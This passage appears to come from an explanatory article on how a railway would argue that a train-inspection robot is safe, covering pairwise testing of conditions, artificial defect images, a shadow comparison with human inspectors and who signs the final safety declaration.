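| Evidence on conditions | The tests cover the expected lighting, dirt and weather |
| Evidence from use | People and the robot inspected the same trains for a set period |
| Acceptance | An independent assessor reviews the evidence, and the railway declares the risk acceptable |

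Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. Walter and Hegemann suggest covering every pair of values instead, which would take only a few dozen combinations in this example. They cite research showing that many failures come from one condition or a combination of two. Testing pairs could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet, dirty part in poor light.

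Real defects are also scarce, so the team plans to make some artificially, for example by damaging parts on purpose or generating images. If the team used the same technique for the training and test images, the model might learn to recognise the technique instead of the damage. Walter and Hegemann therefore recommend a different technique for each set.

The comparison with human inspectors, which Walter and Hegemann call a shadow experiment, is the most important evidence and the hardest to interpret. The new system has to be at least as safe overall as the old one, but nobody knows how many defects the inspectors miss. Inspectors and the model may also miss different defects. Suppose that, of 100 defects, people miss 20 and the model misses 15, including ten that people caught. The model misses fewer, but the change is not safer if those ten are cracked axle parts and the 15 that only the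 model caught are loose covers. Walter and Hegemann consider letting gains offset losses only between functions with the same safety rating, but leave the question to future research.

Under the European rules, whoever proposes the change makes the final declaration, which here is the railway. A manager therefore signs for the whole argument, where an inspector used to sign for one train. If a torn connection later causes an accident in heavy snow, investigators can check whether the argument covered snow. If it did not, the railway used the model outside the conditions it had accepted. If it did, investigators can examine the snow tests and ask the supplier who ran them and the assessor who approved them why the tests did not reveal the problem.
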